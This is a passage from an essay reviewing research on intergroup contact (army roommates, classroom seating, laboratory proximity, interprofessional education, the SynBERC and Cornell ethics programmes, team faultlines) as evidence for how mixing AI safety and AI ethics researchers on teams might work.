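Only 2 of the 140 samples came from experiments, so nearly all of this evidence is correlational. The pattern could have other causes, such as differences in how many bad encounters people have. People who have many good encounters with an advantaged group tend to have few bad ones, and a bad encounter is a vivid reminder of injustice. When Reimer and Sengupta accounted for bad encounters, good ones no longer had any link with collective action, and their link with perceived injustice shrank to −0.05, with a margin of error that just included zero. In Hässler and colleagues' data too, some of the strongest negative correlations came from people who reported few bad encounters.

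Contact can even make people more aware of inequality. Reimer and Sengupta cite a study in which Inuit more exposed to non-indigenous Canadians perceived more discrimination against their group than Inuit who lived in relative isolation. An ethics researcher who joins a safety team may likewise discover how much larger the team's computing budget is than that of ethics researchers.

So bad encounters may alert people to injustice, rather than friendly contact leading them to accept it. An employer faces much the same problem under either explanation. Colleagues can be polite to each other while working under an unfair rule, and if people notice unfairness mainly when someone treats them badly, a polite team will be slow to point it out.

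Fewer complaints are a bad sign only if the grievance remains. The students in Saguy and colleagues' experiment were wrong to expect fair treatment, because the other group had all the power and used it selfishly. If both groups on a team have an equal say, a member who stops worrying about fairness may be right to do so. The objection is therefore most serious for teams that lack equal status, and it is a reason to settle who can decide what before trying to make everyone friends.

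Saguy and colleagues suggest that groups discuss both what they have in common and the inequality between them. Hässler and colleagues suggest that members of the advantaged group acknowledge the inequality openly. Both ideas are reasonable, but neither team of researchers tested its own suggestion. The American video calls also suggest that discussing differences can undo the warmth that contact creates. A company could also record how often each group's objections changed a decision, which would reveal an imbalance even if team members were too friendly to mention it.

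## Proximity: soldiers, pupils and scientists placed side by side

A manager can move desks in an afternoon, while negotiating who can block a release might take months. If proximity were enough to improve relations, mixed teams would have less need for shared tasks or equal authority. Researchers have tested whether sharing barracks or classrooms leads people to think better of a neighbour's group. The results are more encouraging in universities, where researchers have tested whether neighbours start working together.

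### Living together

Finseraas and Kotsadam argue that the Norwegian army meets all four of Allport's conditions. Recruits hold the same rank, share their unit's goals, rely on each other for daily tasks and answer to officers who insist on cooperation. For their 2017 paper, *Does personal contact with ethnic minorities affect anti-immigrant sentiments?*, they gave personnel officers a spreadsheet that randomly assigned recruits to rooms for eight weeks of basic training. Most rooms held six people. Some ethnic Norwegians shared a room with at least one soldier who had a parent born outside the West, and others lived only with ethnic Norwegians. Roommates cleaned the room for inspection every morning, served in the same platoon, usually formed a team within it and could not sleep off the base.

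Having a minority roommate improved recruits' opinion of immigrants' work ethic. It had only small, statistically insignificant effects on the main outcome, which was whether recruits thought immigrants should have the same right to social assistance as Norwegians, and on whether they thought immigration made Norway a better place to live. This makes sense, because a recruit who scrubs floors beside someone every morning learns how hard that person works but not much about the welfare budget. An ethics researcher who shares an office with a safety researcher might likewise come to respect the colleague's effort without agreeing that safety research deserves more money.

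The study was smaller than planned because only about half of the contingent used the random room lists. That left 577 soldiers who answered both surveys. Only 116 of them had a minority roommate, so Finseraas and Kotsadam could easily have missed a modest effect.

There is some evidence that living together also affects how recruits treat strangers. Finseraas, Hanson and colleagues, in *Trust, Ethnic Diversity, and Personal Contact*, had soldiers play a trust game, in which one player decides how much money to entrust to another. Soldiers who had shared a room with minority soldiers showed more trust in an unspecified immigrant. Soldiers from more ethnically diverse areas generally trusted minorities less, but this link disappeared among those randomly assigned minority roommates.

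Men's attitudes towards women also changed, but only temporarily. Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021), in *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, randomly assigned female recruits to some Norwegian squads but not others. After eight weeks of living and working with women, men were 14 percentage points more likely to think mixed teams performed at least as well as single-sex ones. The 2018 version also reports an 8-point rise in the share who thought household work should be divided equally.

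In a survey six months later, the attitudes of the men who had lived with women no longer differed much from those of the men who hadn't. After military service, they were no more likely to choose fields of study, occupations or workplaces with a higher share of women. Dahl and colleagues conclude that such effects are unlikely to last without continuing intensive exposure. But the mixing didn't harm men's performance or satisfaction, so an early loss of output like the one in Ghosh's factory isn't inevitable.

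Men's opinions are only part of what matters, though. Nina Rones, a researcher who followed Norwegian squads, saw women get better at traditionally male tasks in an all-female squad, where there were no men to take over the tasks or overrule them, according to Science Norway. Rones also thinks people have generalised too freely from small studies of mixed-gender rooms. On a mixed AI team, safety researchers might come to approve of the arrangement while doing all the programming, which would leave their ethics colleagues with less practice than they'd get in a separate team.

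Recruits in the army experiments shared both a room and work, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two. They are closer to a test of contact under the best conditions than to a test of office seating.

### Sitting together

School seating is a better model for office seating. Elwert, Keller and Kotsadam (2020), in *Rearranging the Desk Chairs*, randomised the seating in 186 classrooms at 39 Hungarian schools for one semester to test whether sitting beside a Roma classmate would make other pupils discriminate less against Roma, the country's largest ethnic minority and a frequent target of bullying. Deskmates sat together for about 20 hours a week, with some group work but mostly lectures.

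The following spring, the researchers asked pupils to imagine that a classmate on a trip to the zoo had forgotten the money for a ticket. For a random half of pupils, the question described this classmate as Roma. Among non-Roma pupils who hadn't had a Roma deskmate, 67% said they would lend the money to a classmate of unstated ethnicity, and about 18 percentage points fewer would lend it to a Roma classmate. A semester beside a Roma deskmate did not narrow this gap. It was 3 points wider among pupils who had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61). These pupils were also no more likely to have a Roma child among their best friends, and they liked sitting next to their deskmate less than other pupils did.

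Elwert and colleagues present this as evidence of no effect, which is too strong. Judging by the p-value, the margin of error for the lending result runs from a gap about 15 points wider to one about 9 points narrower. An effect as large as the average in Lowe's review would narrow the gap by about 4 points, which the experiment can't rule out. The seating plan also ended in January, a few months before the survey, so a short-lived improvement could have disappeared by then.

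In classes with a larger share of Roma pupils, non-Roma pupils were more likely to have a Roma friend but discriminated just as much, so here too friendship didn't generalise to the wider group. The published version, Elwert and colleagues (2023), reports a similar lack of effect across year groups with different shares of Roma pupils.

Rohrer, Keller and Elwert (2021), in *Proximity can induce diverse friendships*, analysed random seating in 182 Hungarian classrooms and found that sitting together raised the chance of a mutual friendship from 15% to 22%. It increased pupils' inclination to become friends equally whether or not they had the same ethnicity. This can be reconciled with the finding that a Roma deskmate didn't lead to Roma friends, because that study measured whether non-Roma pupils had any Roma friends. About 30% already did, so making another wouldn't have changed their answer.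 An equal increase in inclination may also produce fewer new friendships between pupils who were less likely to become friends in the first place.

Most of these pupils had known each other for at least two years, and those without a Roma deskmate often had Roma classmates a few desks away, so sitting together gave them limited scope to learn more about each other. The Norwegian recruits, by contrast, arrived as strangers. Seating researchers together will probably help less if they have shared a floor for years than if they come from two departments that have never met.

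### Starting joint research

Studies of scientists have counted joint papers and grant applications rather than measuring attitudes. The removal of asbestos from the Jussieu campus in Paris created something close to an experiment. From 1997, a public agency cleared the buildings in stages and moved laboratories, often at short notice and with little regard for whom they wanted as neighbours. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) used 39,527 publications to follow pairs of laboratories before and after the moves, which brought 383 pairs into the same building and separated 248.

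Catalini reports that sharing a building made two laboratories 3.5 times more likely to collaborate. Their chance of publishing together in a given year rose by about 1.5 percentage points, which is large given that only 0.4% of all pairs did so each year. The increase didn't start until at least two years after a move, and it was about twice as large for laboratories on the same floor. The agency did not assign locations at random, but joint work hadn't been rising before the moves, so the agency probably wasn't just putting existing partners together.

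Catalini attributes the increase mainly to a reduction in the time and effort it takes to find a suitable collaborator, since people who share a building meet by chance and find out what each other is working on. Collaboration did not clearly drop when laboratories moved apart, although the estimate is imprecise. A drop would be expected if proximity helped mainly by making the work itself easier, by letting neighbours meet at short notice and explain complicated ideas face to face. The economist Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, likewise concludes that proximity matters for starting a working relationship and much less for continuing one.

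Some of the new partnerships replaced others. While a laboratory was away from its original location, the share of its campus collaborations with partners in the same building was 1.6 percentage points higher, and the share with laboratories elsewhere on campus was 3.7 points lower. An employer who counted only the new partnerships would overstate the benefit of a move.

Even a brief meeting can lead to joint work. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues studied 402 researchers at an event for people interested in Harvard grants for medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evenings, where the organizers randomly assigned them to rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 90 minutes they took turns standing by a poster of their own idea and looking at other people's. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with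 all the posters and contact details, so the main difference between people who had shared a room and those who hadn't was the chance to talk.

Being in the same room raised the share of pairs who applied for a grant together from 0.16% to 0.28%, an increase of 75%, with a margin of error from 4% to 112%. The absolute effect was small, as 19 pairs from the same room applied together and about 11 would have done so anyway. Participants also had a reason to look for partners, because every application needed at least two people. Neither having adjacent posters nor attending on the same evening made a significant difference. The benefit seems to have come from the organized exchange of ideas rather than from physical closeness alone.

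### Similar and distant fields

Safety and ethics researchers often differ in training and in what they read, so it matters whether proximity helps people from distant fields. The two studies conflict on this. The increase at Jussieu came mostly from laboratories whose earlier papers had little overlap in keywords or references, but the increase at Harvard came from people in the same clinical area, such as two neurologists. Their rate of joint applications rose from 0.35% to 0.94%, while the rate for pairs from different areas did not rise.

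Both results are tentative. Catalini's estimates for distant laboratories are statistically significant only at the 10% level, and those for similar laboratories are so imprecise that the effect may not differ between the two kinds. The Harvard result is based on only 11 pairs who shared both a room and a clinical area.

The time available may explain some of the conflict. Harvard's applicants had about a month to find a partner and write a proposal, which favours people who already use the same methods and vocabulary, while the Jussieu laboratories had years. Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering serendipity*, followed the Harvard participants for six years, using electronic badges to identify who had talked to whom. For pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, talking led to an estimated 1.2 more joint papers, but the margin of error includes zero and only about 2% of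 pairs had this partial overlap. Pairs from the same area wrote roughly one fewer joint paper if they had talked, and cited each other less, which Lane and colleagues attribute to competition. Pairs from unrelated areas gained little from talking, even after six years.

If partial overlap is best, the choice of neighbours matters. An interpretability researcher and an ethics researcher who studies transparency could probably find a joint project, while a specialist in loss of control and a specialist in labour rights might get along without ever finding one. However, none of these studies involved fields that doubted each other's worth. A chemist at Jussieu may have struggled to understand the physicists next door, but is unlikely to have thought that physics was a distraction from real problems.

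### Why proximity affects joint work more than attitudes

A scientist needs only one good partner to start a project. The eight or so extra pairs at Harvard included at most 16 of the 402 participants (4%), enough to increase joint applications by 75%. A programme meant to improve participants' opinions of another group would look like a failure if it worked for only 4% of them.

Scientists can also choose which neighbour to work with. They will probably pick someone unusually sympathetic to their own field, and warming to an atypical member of a group does less to improve their attitude to the whole group.

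Proximity makes partners easier to find, which helps people who would welcome a partner from the other field but don't know one, though not people who consider the other field worthless and so aren't looking. It is therefore a better remedy for separation than for hostility. This is modestly good news, since separation seems to be the more common problem between safety and ethics researchers.

Neighbours may also learn from each other without working together. Laboratories that had shared a building for five years or more cited literature that was about 20% more similar, even excluding their joint papers. If safety and ethics researchers shared a building, they might engage more with each other's field in their papers, whatever their opinion of that field.

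### Seating safety and ethics researchers together

Suppose a company moves 10 ethics researchers onto a floor with 20 safety researchers and gives them no shared tasks. If the chance of a joint project rose by 0.12 percentage points for each of the 200 possible safety-ethics pairs, as at Harvard, the company could expect about a quarter of an extra project. The Jussieu figure would give three a year, but this is too optimistic because it describes pairs of whole laboratories, each with many people who might find a partner. But years on the same floor should have more effect than 90 minutes of posters. A reasonable guess is a few joint projects over several years, with few or none in the first two.

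The two groups' opinions of each other would probably change too little to notice. Eight weeks in the same barracks, with shared work and strict officers, improved only one of the three attitudes to immigrants that Finseraas and Kotsadam measured. Pupils who spent a semester at the same desk showed no measurable change in discrimination. Office workers can avoid their neighbours more easily than soldiers or pupils can, by wearing headphones, working from home or having lunch with their own group.

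How long the arrangement should last depends on its purpose. If the company wants joint projects, a temporary move may be enough, because researchers who have found a useful colleague can still call that person from another floor. The Jussieu evidence for this is imperfect, since the laboratories that moved apart tended to be in related fields and could stay in touch in other ways. If the company wants better attitudes, the Norwegian follow-up suggests that sending everyone back to their own department would undo most of the improvement within six months.

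## Contact between professions: medicine, social work and synthetic biology

People enter AI safety and AI ethics through training and work, just as they become doctors, social workers or biologists. Contact between professions is therefore the closest precedent for a mixed team, although the evidence is weaker than that from the cricket leagues or the Mexican chat rooms. Health care educators have long designed courses with contact theory in mind, but have seldom tested them against a comparison group. In synthetic biology and nanotechnology, research centres hired social scientists to work alongside engineers, much as an AI company might add an ethics researcher to a safety team. Most of the evidence on those cases comes from the people involved, and some of them fell out with each other.

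### Medical and social work students

*Intergroup Contact Between Professional Groups* (Hewstone, Carpenter and colleagues, 1994) evaluated two programmes that brought future doctors and social workers together. *Understanding interprofessional education as an intergroup encounter* (Carpenter and Dickinson, 2016) describes how the organizers of this series of courses at Bristol University, which also included nursing students, tried to meet every condition in the theory. Attendance was compulsory, and the head of the medical students' department spoke at the opening session to show support. To give the groups equal status, the organizers told them that everyone was in the final year of training. A doctor and a social worker or nurse led each session together, and students worked in mixed pairs on tasks such as planning how to handle a case. These activities took about two and a half days.

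Some students were nervous beforehand. Medical students expected "doctor bashing", and social work students admitted prejudice against doctors. By the end, social work students saw medical students as more caring and less detached, while medical students thought social workers dithered less and had more life experience. Both groups felt they knew more about the other's duties. Attitudes improved more among students who rated the programme's design highly. This is weak support for contact theory's conditions, because a student who enjoyed the course would probably rate both the organizers and the other profession generously.

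Hewstone and colleagues found more change in the second of their two Bristol programmes, which lasted longer and introduced participants to several members of the other profession instead of one. This agrees with the experiment in which Hindus changed their beliefs about Muslims in general only if they worked with several of them. But the second programme's greater length could also explain the result.

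Attitudes got worse in 19% of cases, according to an earlier chapter by Dickinson and Carpenter, published in the same volume as Colyer, Jones and Helme's *Pragmatic approaches and the Theory-Practice Relationship in Interprofessional Education*. Part of this is probably noise, since people who rate a group twice rarely give the same answers. A comparison group would have shown how much, but the Bristol programmes didn't have one. No one followed the students into their jobs either, so the improvement may have faded, as it did among the Norwegian recruits who had lived with women.

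Another course seems to have done harm overall. Mandy, Milton and Mandy (2004), in *Professional stereotyping and interprofessional education*, measured what physiotherapy and podiatry students thought of each other before and after a semester of shared education, and found that the course had reinforced their stereotypes. Carpenter and Dickinson cite this study only as evidence that professional stereotypes form early, and they leave out the 19% figure, so their review makes shared training look safer than it is.

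### Three ways of handling group labels

The Bristol organizers kept reminding students of their profession and asked them to speak or act as a doctor, nurse or social worker. This seems an odd way to reduce prejudice. In a classic experiment, the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided schoolboys into two arbitrary groups. The boys gave more money to members of their own group than to members of the other, even when that left their own group with less in absolute terms. A professional identity that took years of training to earn could presumably cause more favouritism than an arbitrary label.

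The psychologists Marilynn Brewer and Norman Miller proposed an alternative, which is for people to set the labels aside and get to know each other as individuals, as Sarah and Bill rather than as an occupational therapist and a social worker. The Bristol nurses leaned towards this view. One of them wrote, "There is a human being underneath the uniform". This approach probably makes the first week more relaxed, but Sarah may come to like Bill without thinking any better of social workers.

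Another option is to adopt a common identity. Nurses and social workers might see themselves as "mental health workers", for instance. Carpenter and Dickinson doubt that professionals would accept a new label unless they valued it more than the old one, and suggest that "psychological therapist" would be more popular because it sounds more prestigious. In AI, a common label might also seem to belong to one side. "Sociotechnical AI safety" already describes work that draws on both fields, but an ethics researcher could take it as an invitation to join the safety community.

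The Bristol programmes followed a third approach, from Miles Hewstone and Rupert Brown, in which the groups keep distinct and equally valued roles. Each group contributes knowledge that the other lacks and admits that the other is better at some things. The members also have to seem typical of their professions. This partly worked at Bristol. Medical and nursing students agreed that nurses were caring, dedicated and good at communicating, and that medical students were confident. But medical students saw the nursing students as only slightly typical of nurses, perhaps because these students were taking degrees, which was unusual for nurses at the time.

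Stressing group labels can also increase anxiety and distrust. Hewstone and other colleagues later recommended contact that is both personal and explicitly between groups, so that participants get to know someone as an individual and still remember that he is a social worker. Pettigrew proposed reaching much the same result in stages, by delaying any mention of the labels. The Bristol evaluations can't show which approach is best because every programme kept the labels.

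The condition that professions be "equally valued" is the hard one to meet. In a later course at Birmingham, social workers, nurses and occupational therapists conceded that psychiatrists and psychologists were superior in leadership and academic rigour, and claimed superiority in communication and practical skills. But leadership and rigour usually decide who wins an argument. On a mixed AI team, members might agree that the safety researchers are rigorous and the ethics researchers are conscientious. Everyone would feel appreciated, but the ethics researchers would still lose most disputes about how to design a test.

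A safer division would give each side authority over particular decisions. For example, the ethics researchers might choose which groups of users to test a model on, and the safety researchers might choose how to stop the model from detecting the test. Each side would then need the other's expertise, and neither would be on the team merely to represent a virtue.

### A two-year course that changed few stereotypes

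The Birmingham course was much longer than Bristol's and closer to working life. Carpenter, Barnes and colleagues, in *Outcomes of interprofessional education for Community Mental Health Services in England*, followed 111 experienced health and social care professionals, rather than students who had yet to start work, through two years of part-time study. Yet the participants' positive stereotypes of each other's professions hardly strengthened, nor did their negative ones weaken much.

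One reason was that participants didn't see each other as typical. They thought that people who had chosen the course were open-minded and willing to change, unlike the colleagues who had stayed away, so they didn't treat a pleasant social worker on the course as evidence about social workers in general. The participants had, in effect, formed a new ingroup and begun to stereotype everyone outside it. A mixed team of AI researchers could easily do the same, and decide that its own members are sensible but many other people in both fields are zealots.

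The course also had very few psychiatrists and psychologists, the professions that participants liked least and considered poor team players. Colleagues in the same mental health teams who hadn't enrolled rated both professions more highly. They may have been thinking of the particular psychiatrist they worked with, while the participants were thinking of psychiatrists in general. The course may also have attracted people who already had more trouble with these colleagues, since participants reported more conflict over their roles from the start.

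Observers noticed that participants tended to sit and talk with members of their own profession. Participants did little joint work and weren't asked to explore how their professions differed. So two years in the same classroom gave them less contact in Allport's sense than the course's length suggests, which may explain why a course at Bristol that lasted days appeared to change attitudes more.

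The course did not change participants' stereotypes, but it did improve how their teams worked and how their clients fared. Kreindler and colleagues, who study group identity in health care, complained in 2012 that the evaluators' preoccupation with attitudes had led them to play down this success. Kreindler's group sees stereotypes as a symptom of how an organization arranges relations between groups, and argues that this arrangement needs to change. An employer might reasonably agree, since a mixed AI team that produces better evaluations is worth having whatever its members think of each other's fields. The objection is less persuasive if the purpose is to reduce hostility between the two AI fields, because that depends on views of people outside the team.

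### Why other courses failed

Other courses left out conditions that Bristol had tried to provide. In Australia, dental students who shared a programme with medical students felt like "second class citizens" because the organizers had built it around the medical students' needs. The two groups attended large lectures and laboratory sessions together, but split up by profession for small-group problem solving, the part in which people make friends. An evaluation of joint learning in British health and social care workplaces found that managers had given little support, staff expected little from "just another initiative", and hardly any joint work took place. (In both cases the evaluators used contact theory to explain a disappointing result after the event, when it is easy to find a missing condition.)

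A Canadian programme planned around the conditions did only slightly better. Its participants were volunteers who already had very positive attitudes to working with other professions, and their scores rose only slightly after eight hours of case simulations and presentations. By contrast, staff at Moray House college in Edinburgh in the 1980s found an "alarming" amount of negative stereotyping after students of social work, community work and education had shared lectures and seminars, so they redesigned the course to protect each group's identity. Some attitudes improved, especially among the future teachers, but the students whom staff thought most prejudiced were persistent truants, which suggests that even a course people are meant to attend can end up reaching mainly those who are willing to take part.

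Two evaluations had comparison groups. In one, first-year students from six health professions chose to join small mixed groups, and they came to see the various professions as more caring and less subservient than non-participants did. The other aimed to allocate students at random to discussions, a joint work placement or neither. The researchers struggled to do this and had too few participants to compare the groups properly, though attitudes improved in both kinds of training. In a 2013 review, after decades of such courses, Hugh Barr, a specialist in interprofessional education, still described the case for using contact theory in them as tentative.

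Medicine and social work are an easier test of intergroup contact theory than AI safety and AI ethics in at least one way, because a doctor and a social worker who disagree about treatment still agree that the patient needs help.

### The ethics programme at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) was a group of university laboratories, led from Berkeley, that aimed to turn biology into an engineering discipline. It was founded in 2006 and ran for ten years on a grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), according to EBRC's *Synberc (Synthetic Biology Research Center)*. The NSF insisted that the centre include an ethics component. The biologists gladly accepted, but Rabinow and Bennett (2009), who took on the work, recall that neither the biologists nor the NSF had a clear idea of what it would look like or do.

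Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at Berkeley, and his colleague Gaymon Bennett proposed an alternative to ELSI, the standard approach at the time. ELSI, short for "ethical, legal and social implications", was the name of a programme attached to the Human Genome Project. In ELSI work, scientists make discoveries and other people study the consequences. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argued that collaboration required more than observation, advice and submitting to oversight. They wanted anthropologists, ethicists and biologists to work on shared problems from the beginning, and named their programme Human Practices.

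In their review of *Designing Human Practices*, Rabinow and Bennett's 2012 book about the experience, Balmer and Bulpin describe the ambition as close to a complete change in how scientists see themselves and do their work. One guiding principle was "flourishing", which covered dignity, friendship and justice. It applied to life in the laboratory as well as to its products, so biologists found that the ethics component they had agreed to was partly about them.

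Even responsibility for practical dangers was unclear. The centre's own description of the programme, *SynBERC:Human Practice* on OpenWetWare, assigns intellectual property and security, environmental and health risks to Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and "Ethics and Ontology" to Rabinow. But a New York Times report by Jennifer Gollan, which the campaign group GMWatch reposted as *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), states that the centre hired Rabinow to evaluate security as well as ethics.

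They fell out over security. In March 2010, the NSF complained that some of the centre's research on security and risk seemed "primarily observational in nature" and called for a change of leadership. Rabinow, the head of the programme, had himself written that observation wasn't enough. Six months later, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford and the centre's strategic director, replaced him. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left.

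### Conflicting accounts of the breakdown

Rabinow told the newspaper that he had proposed practical ways to improve security and that the centre had largely ignored them. He called its scientists "profoundly irresponsible" and warned that someone could modify a virus and release it on an aeroplane. Jay Keasling, the centre's director, thought it rather far-fetched that a terrorist would use a company to get and customise genetic sequences. He also thought Rabinow had failed to do his job, or even to explain what he wanted to do.

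The centre's administrator, Kevin Costa, gave a less personal explanation. He said officials had wanted to carry out the security proposals, but nobody came forward to lead. The biologists were waiting for Rabinow, who was waiting for them to show more enthusiasm. Costa also complained that Rabinow never wrote a practical handbook that scientists and companies could understand, or gave the companies the advice they wanted on communicating with the public after a disaster. Rabinow replied that his work wasn't difficult to understand and that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

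It is hard to say who was right about the proposals without seeing the internal memoranda. The NSF's criticism supports Keasling's account, but the NSF declined to explain its reasons. It had also helped to create the problem by requiring an ethics programme without deciding what the programme was for. Balmer and Bulpin, who admire the project's ideas, concede that the book is dense and assumes a lot of its readers. If Rabinow's memoranda were written in the same way, busy engineers may have found them easy to ignore.

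In the book itself, Rabinow and Bennett blame power more than personalities. According to Viseu (2015), who cites the book in *Caring for nanotechnology*, they were the only people at the centre who depended entirely on its money. The newspaper put Rabinow's share at about $723,000 over five years, or 3% of the $23.3 million the NSF had granted the centre. Bundschuh, who reviewed the book in German, notes that the centre expected the social scientists to understand the biologists' work but did not expect the biologists to understand theirs. Rabinow and Bennett concluded that collaboration under such inequality would almost certainly fail without fundamental changes.

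The centre's experience also shows that support from an authority can be superficial. The NSF required an ethics programme and paid for it, but this didn't oblige any biologist to listen to Rabinow. An AI company that announces a mixed team could meet the condition of authority support in the same superficial way.

At SynBERC, an anthropologist warned of catastrophe and the engineers thought his warning far-fetched, whereas in AI some engineers warn of catastrophe and ethics researchers often reply that the danger is speculative. People trained in the humanities and social sciences are evidently not inherently sceptical of extreme risks. AI ethics researchers' scepticism may have more to do with who gives the warning and who benefits from it, so they might give a colleague they trust a fairer hearing.

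By 2013 the programme was called "Practices". Palmer and Endy (2013), in *Synthetic Biology Practices at SynBERC*, described its purpose as helping to evaluate and guide best practices and policies. This description now came from two people based in a bioengineering department, and it was closer to what the NSF and the companies had wanted. Rabinow's name became shorthand among natural scientists and engineers for their worries about working with social scientists. Balmer and Bulpin report that the partnership's failure affected similar projects elsewhere. A public falling-out on the first prominent mixed team in AI could harm other mixed teams in the same way.

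### A social scientist in a nanotechnology facility

Ana Viseu parted from her employer on better terms, but she had many of the same problems. From 2004 to 2007 she was the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility and at the national network it led. The facility was a laboratory with about 30 staff where visiting researchers made very small devices. A 2003 law called for integrating research on social and ethical concerns into federally funded nanotechnology. Viseu hoped to study how the laboratory worked and to develop new ways of doing research with its staff.

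The director asked a job candidate at her interview whether it was too early to study the social implications of nanotechnology, and then asked her to list them. She answered that nobody could list them without first studying the field. The disagreement lasted three years. When she and her supervisor sent 81 undergraduates two articles on how social issues arise in laboratories, the director came to her desk to object. He compared the readings to maths lessons that teach the language of mathematics instead of teaching that two plus two is four.

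Viseu tried to learn her colleagues' work. She took the safety course and spent three nights in the cleanroom making nanoscale structures. Her colleagues became noticeably friendlier, as contact theory would predict. But the director decided to report her cleanroom visits to the NSF as public outreach, even though she was a member of his staff.

Her colleagues welcomed her curiosity more than her expertise. At a meeting about training videos for the equipment, she suggested asking the people who had trouble using it what they found difficult. The room fell silent, and the manager eventually offered to consult those users who were "accommodating". After she gave a talk based on her observations of the laboratory, the director warned colleagues at the next staff meeting to be careful what they said in front of her. He had some reason to be wary, because she was taking notes on the people she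 worked with and later published an article about them. An ethics researcher who joins a safety team partly to audit it would give colleagues the same reason to be wary.

The facility wanted a website with a database of publications on nanotechnology and society. Viseu thought it would be an inferior copy of databases that other groups already maintained, but found that the database was not negotiable. The NSF's annual reviewers rewarded things they could count, and the database featured in every report. Nobody seems to have been displeased with her, and when she left for a university post, the managers asked her to stay another six months.

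This is one person's account of her own job, and the director might remember those meetings differently. Viseu writes that other researchers, mostly women, told her similar stories after her talks, but people with happier experiences had less reason to approach her. Published work, on the other hand, may make collaborations look better than they are. She found that social scientists rarely publish accounts of failed collaborations, and that even the published accounts are mostly ambivalent. *Five rules of thumb for post-ELSI interdisciplinary collaborations*, which draws on more than 48 researcher-years of such work in synthetic biology, likewise observes that researchers have written much less about the everyday struggles of collaboration than about its ideals.

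SynBERC and the Cornell facility differed in field, personalities and ambition. Rabinow wanted to transform the biologists, while Viseu would have settled for asking users about the equipment. Both ran into trouble, which suggests that the arrangement itself was partly to blame, but two cases can't establish this, and neither included a measure of attitudes.

Viseu recommends hiring social scientists in teams rather than singly or in pairs, funding them independently of the laboratory, letting them choose their own activities and having their peers evaluate them. Rabinow and Bennett advise others to remain "adjacent" to the projects they study. Such independence would protect the social scientists' status but weaken cooperation, because a group with its own money, agenda and evaluators no longer needs the engineers, and the engineers don't need it. In the bakery Ghosh studied, attitudes improved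 where workers had to rely on each other. A compromise for AI would give the ethics researchers on a mixed team a budget and a line manager outside the safety department, but make both groups responsible for the same report.

### Faultlines

At her first staff meeting, Viseu differed from most of the room in discipline, sex, seniority and job security at once, a problem that research on teams can help explain. She counted 25 people, six of them women. Halfway through, the manager told the administrative staff that they could leave, and four women walked out. The two women who remained were one who worked on biology and Viseu, whom the manager's colleagues had introduced as the "ethics coordinator".

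Organizational researchers call this kind of split a faultline when it divides a team into subgroups. In a team of six, for example, the three safety researchers might be senior men who write code and the three ethics researchers junior women who don't. The same three people would then tend to end up on each side of any argument. If instead the most senior member were an ethics researcher and one of the safety researchers were a junior woman, the team would be just as diverse, but an argument about workload or pay might put people who disagreed about AI risk on the same side.

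In a 2011 meta-analysis in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, Sherry Thatcher and Pankaj Patel found that teams with stronger demographic faultlines had more conflict, over the work and between people, were less cohesive and performed worse. Differences in sex and race contributed more to strong faultlines than differences in educational or professional background. The associations were weaker in real workplaces than in laboratories, so an employer would likely see a smaller effect than the laboratory average. Still, which safety and ethics researchers are put together probably matters as much as the decision to mix them.

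A single ethics researcher can't form a subgroup, but Carpenter and Dickinson warn that the only representative of a profession is likely to feel marginalised, especially if that person is also in a minority by gender or ethnicity. They advise balanced numbers. The Cornell director regarded the imbalance as simply a matter of budget. He told Viseu that ethics was a small part of the facility's work and "that's why there's only one of you".

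### Different definitions of the problem

Balanced numbers and independent funding would not have settled for Rabinow and Keasling what the ethics programme was for. In a 2007 article in the *Academy of Management Review*, Matthew Cronin and Laurie Weingart described how people with different training tend to understand the same task differently, including its goal and what would count as success. They call these differences "representational gaps". Teammates with such a gap argue over solutions without realising that they are trying to solve different problems, and each finds the other's proposals oddly irrelevant. The article proposes a theory without testing it, but the theory fits both cases well.

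At SynBERC, the companies wanted advice on what to tell the public after an accident, the administrator wanted a handbook, and Rabinow wanted scientists to rethink their responsibilities. Each could sincerely conclude that the others weren't doing the job. At Cornell, the director thought of social issues as a list that someone could complete, after which scientists could return to the laboratory. Viseu thought they had to be discovered by watching the laboratory at work, and her reluctance to supply a list made her look like an underachiever.

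Friendlier relations wouldn't necessarily close such a gap, and may even hide it, since polite colleagues can use the same word for months without noticing that they mean different things by it. On a mixed AI team, "harm" could easily be such a word. One researcher may be looking for rare behaviour that could kill many people, and another for common behaviour that puts some people at a disadvantage. A test with 10,000 ordinary prompts might suit the second researcher but give the first almost no useful information.

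Before starting work, each member could separately write down what the finished evaluation would have to contain for them to call it a success. If the answers differ, the team can look for a design that satisfies both definitions or agree to run two tests. Sometimes the team will find that the employer wants something the new recruit does not want to provide. If SynBERC had held that conversation in 2006, it might have hired someone else to write the handbook and saved both sides five years.

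## Forecasters who disagree about AI risk

SynBERC never got its biologists and anthropologists to work out exactly where they disagreed. In the spring of 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, paid 22 people to work out where they disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that after eight weeks the two sides could describe each other's arguments well but were still almost as far apart as before.

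### Who took part

The study followed a 2022 tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Critics suspected the superforecasters had spent too little time with anyone who could make the case for concern, and the institute designed this study partly to test that.

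The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the risk of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%, and began its search for them with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and paid for the study. The institute wanted collaborative people on both sides, so it probably left out those whose hostility could have fallen the most.

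### Eight weeks of argument

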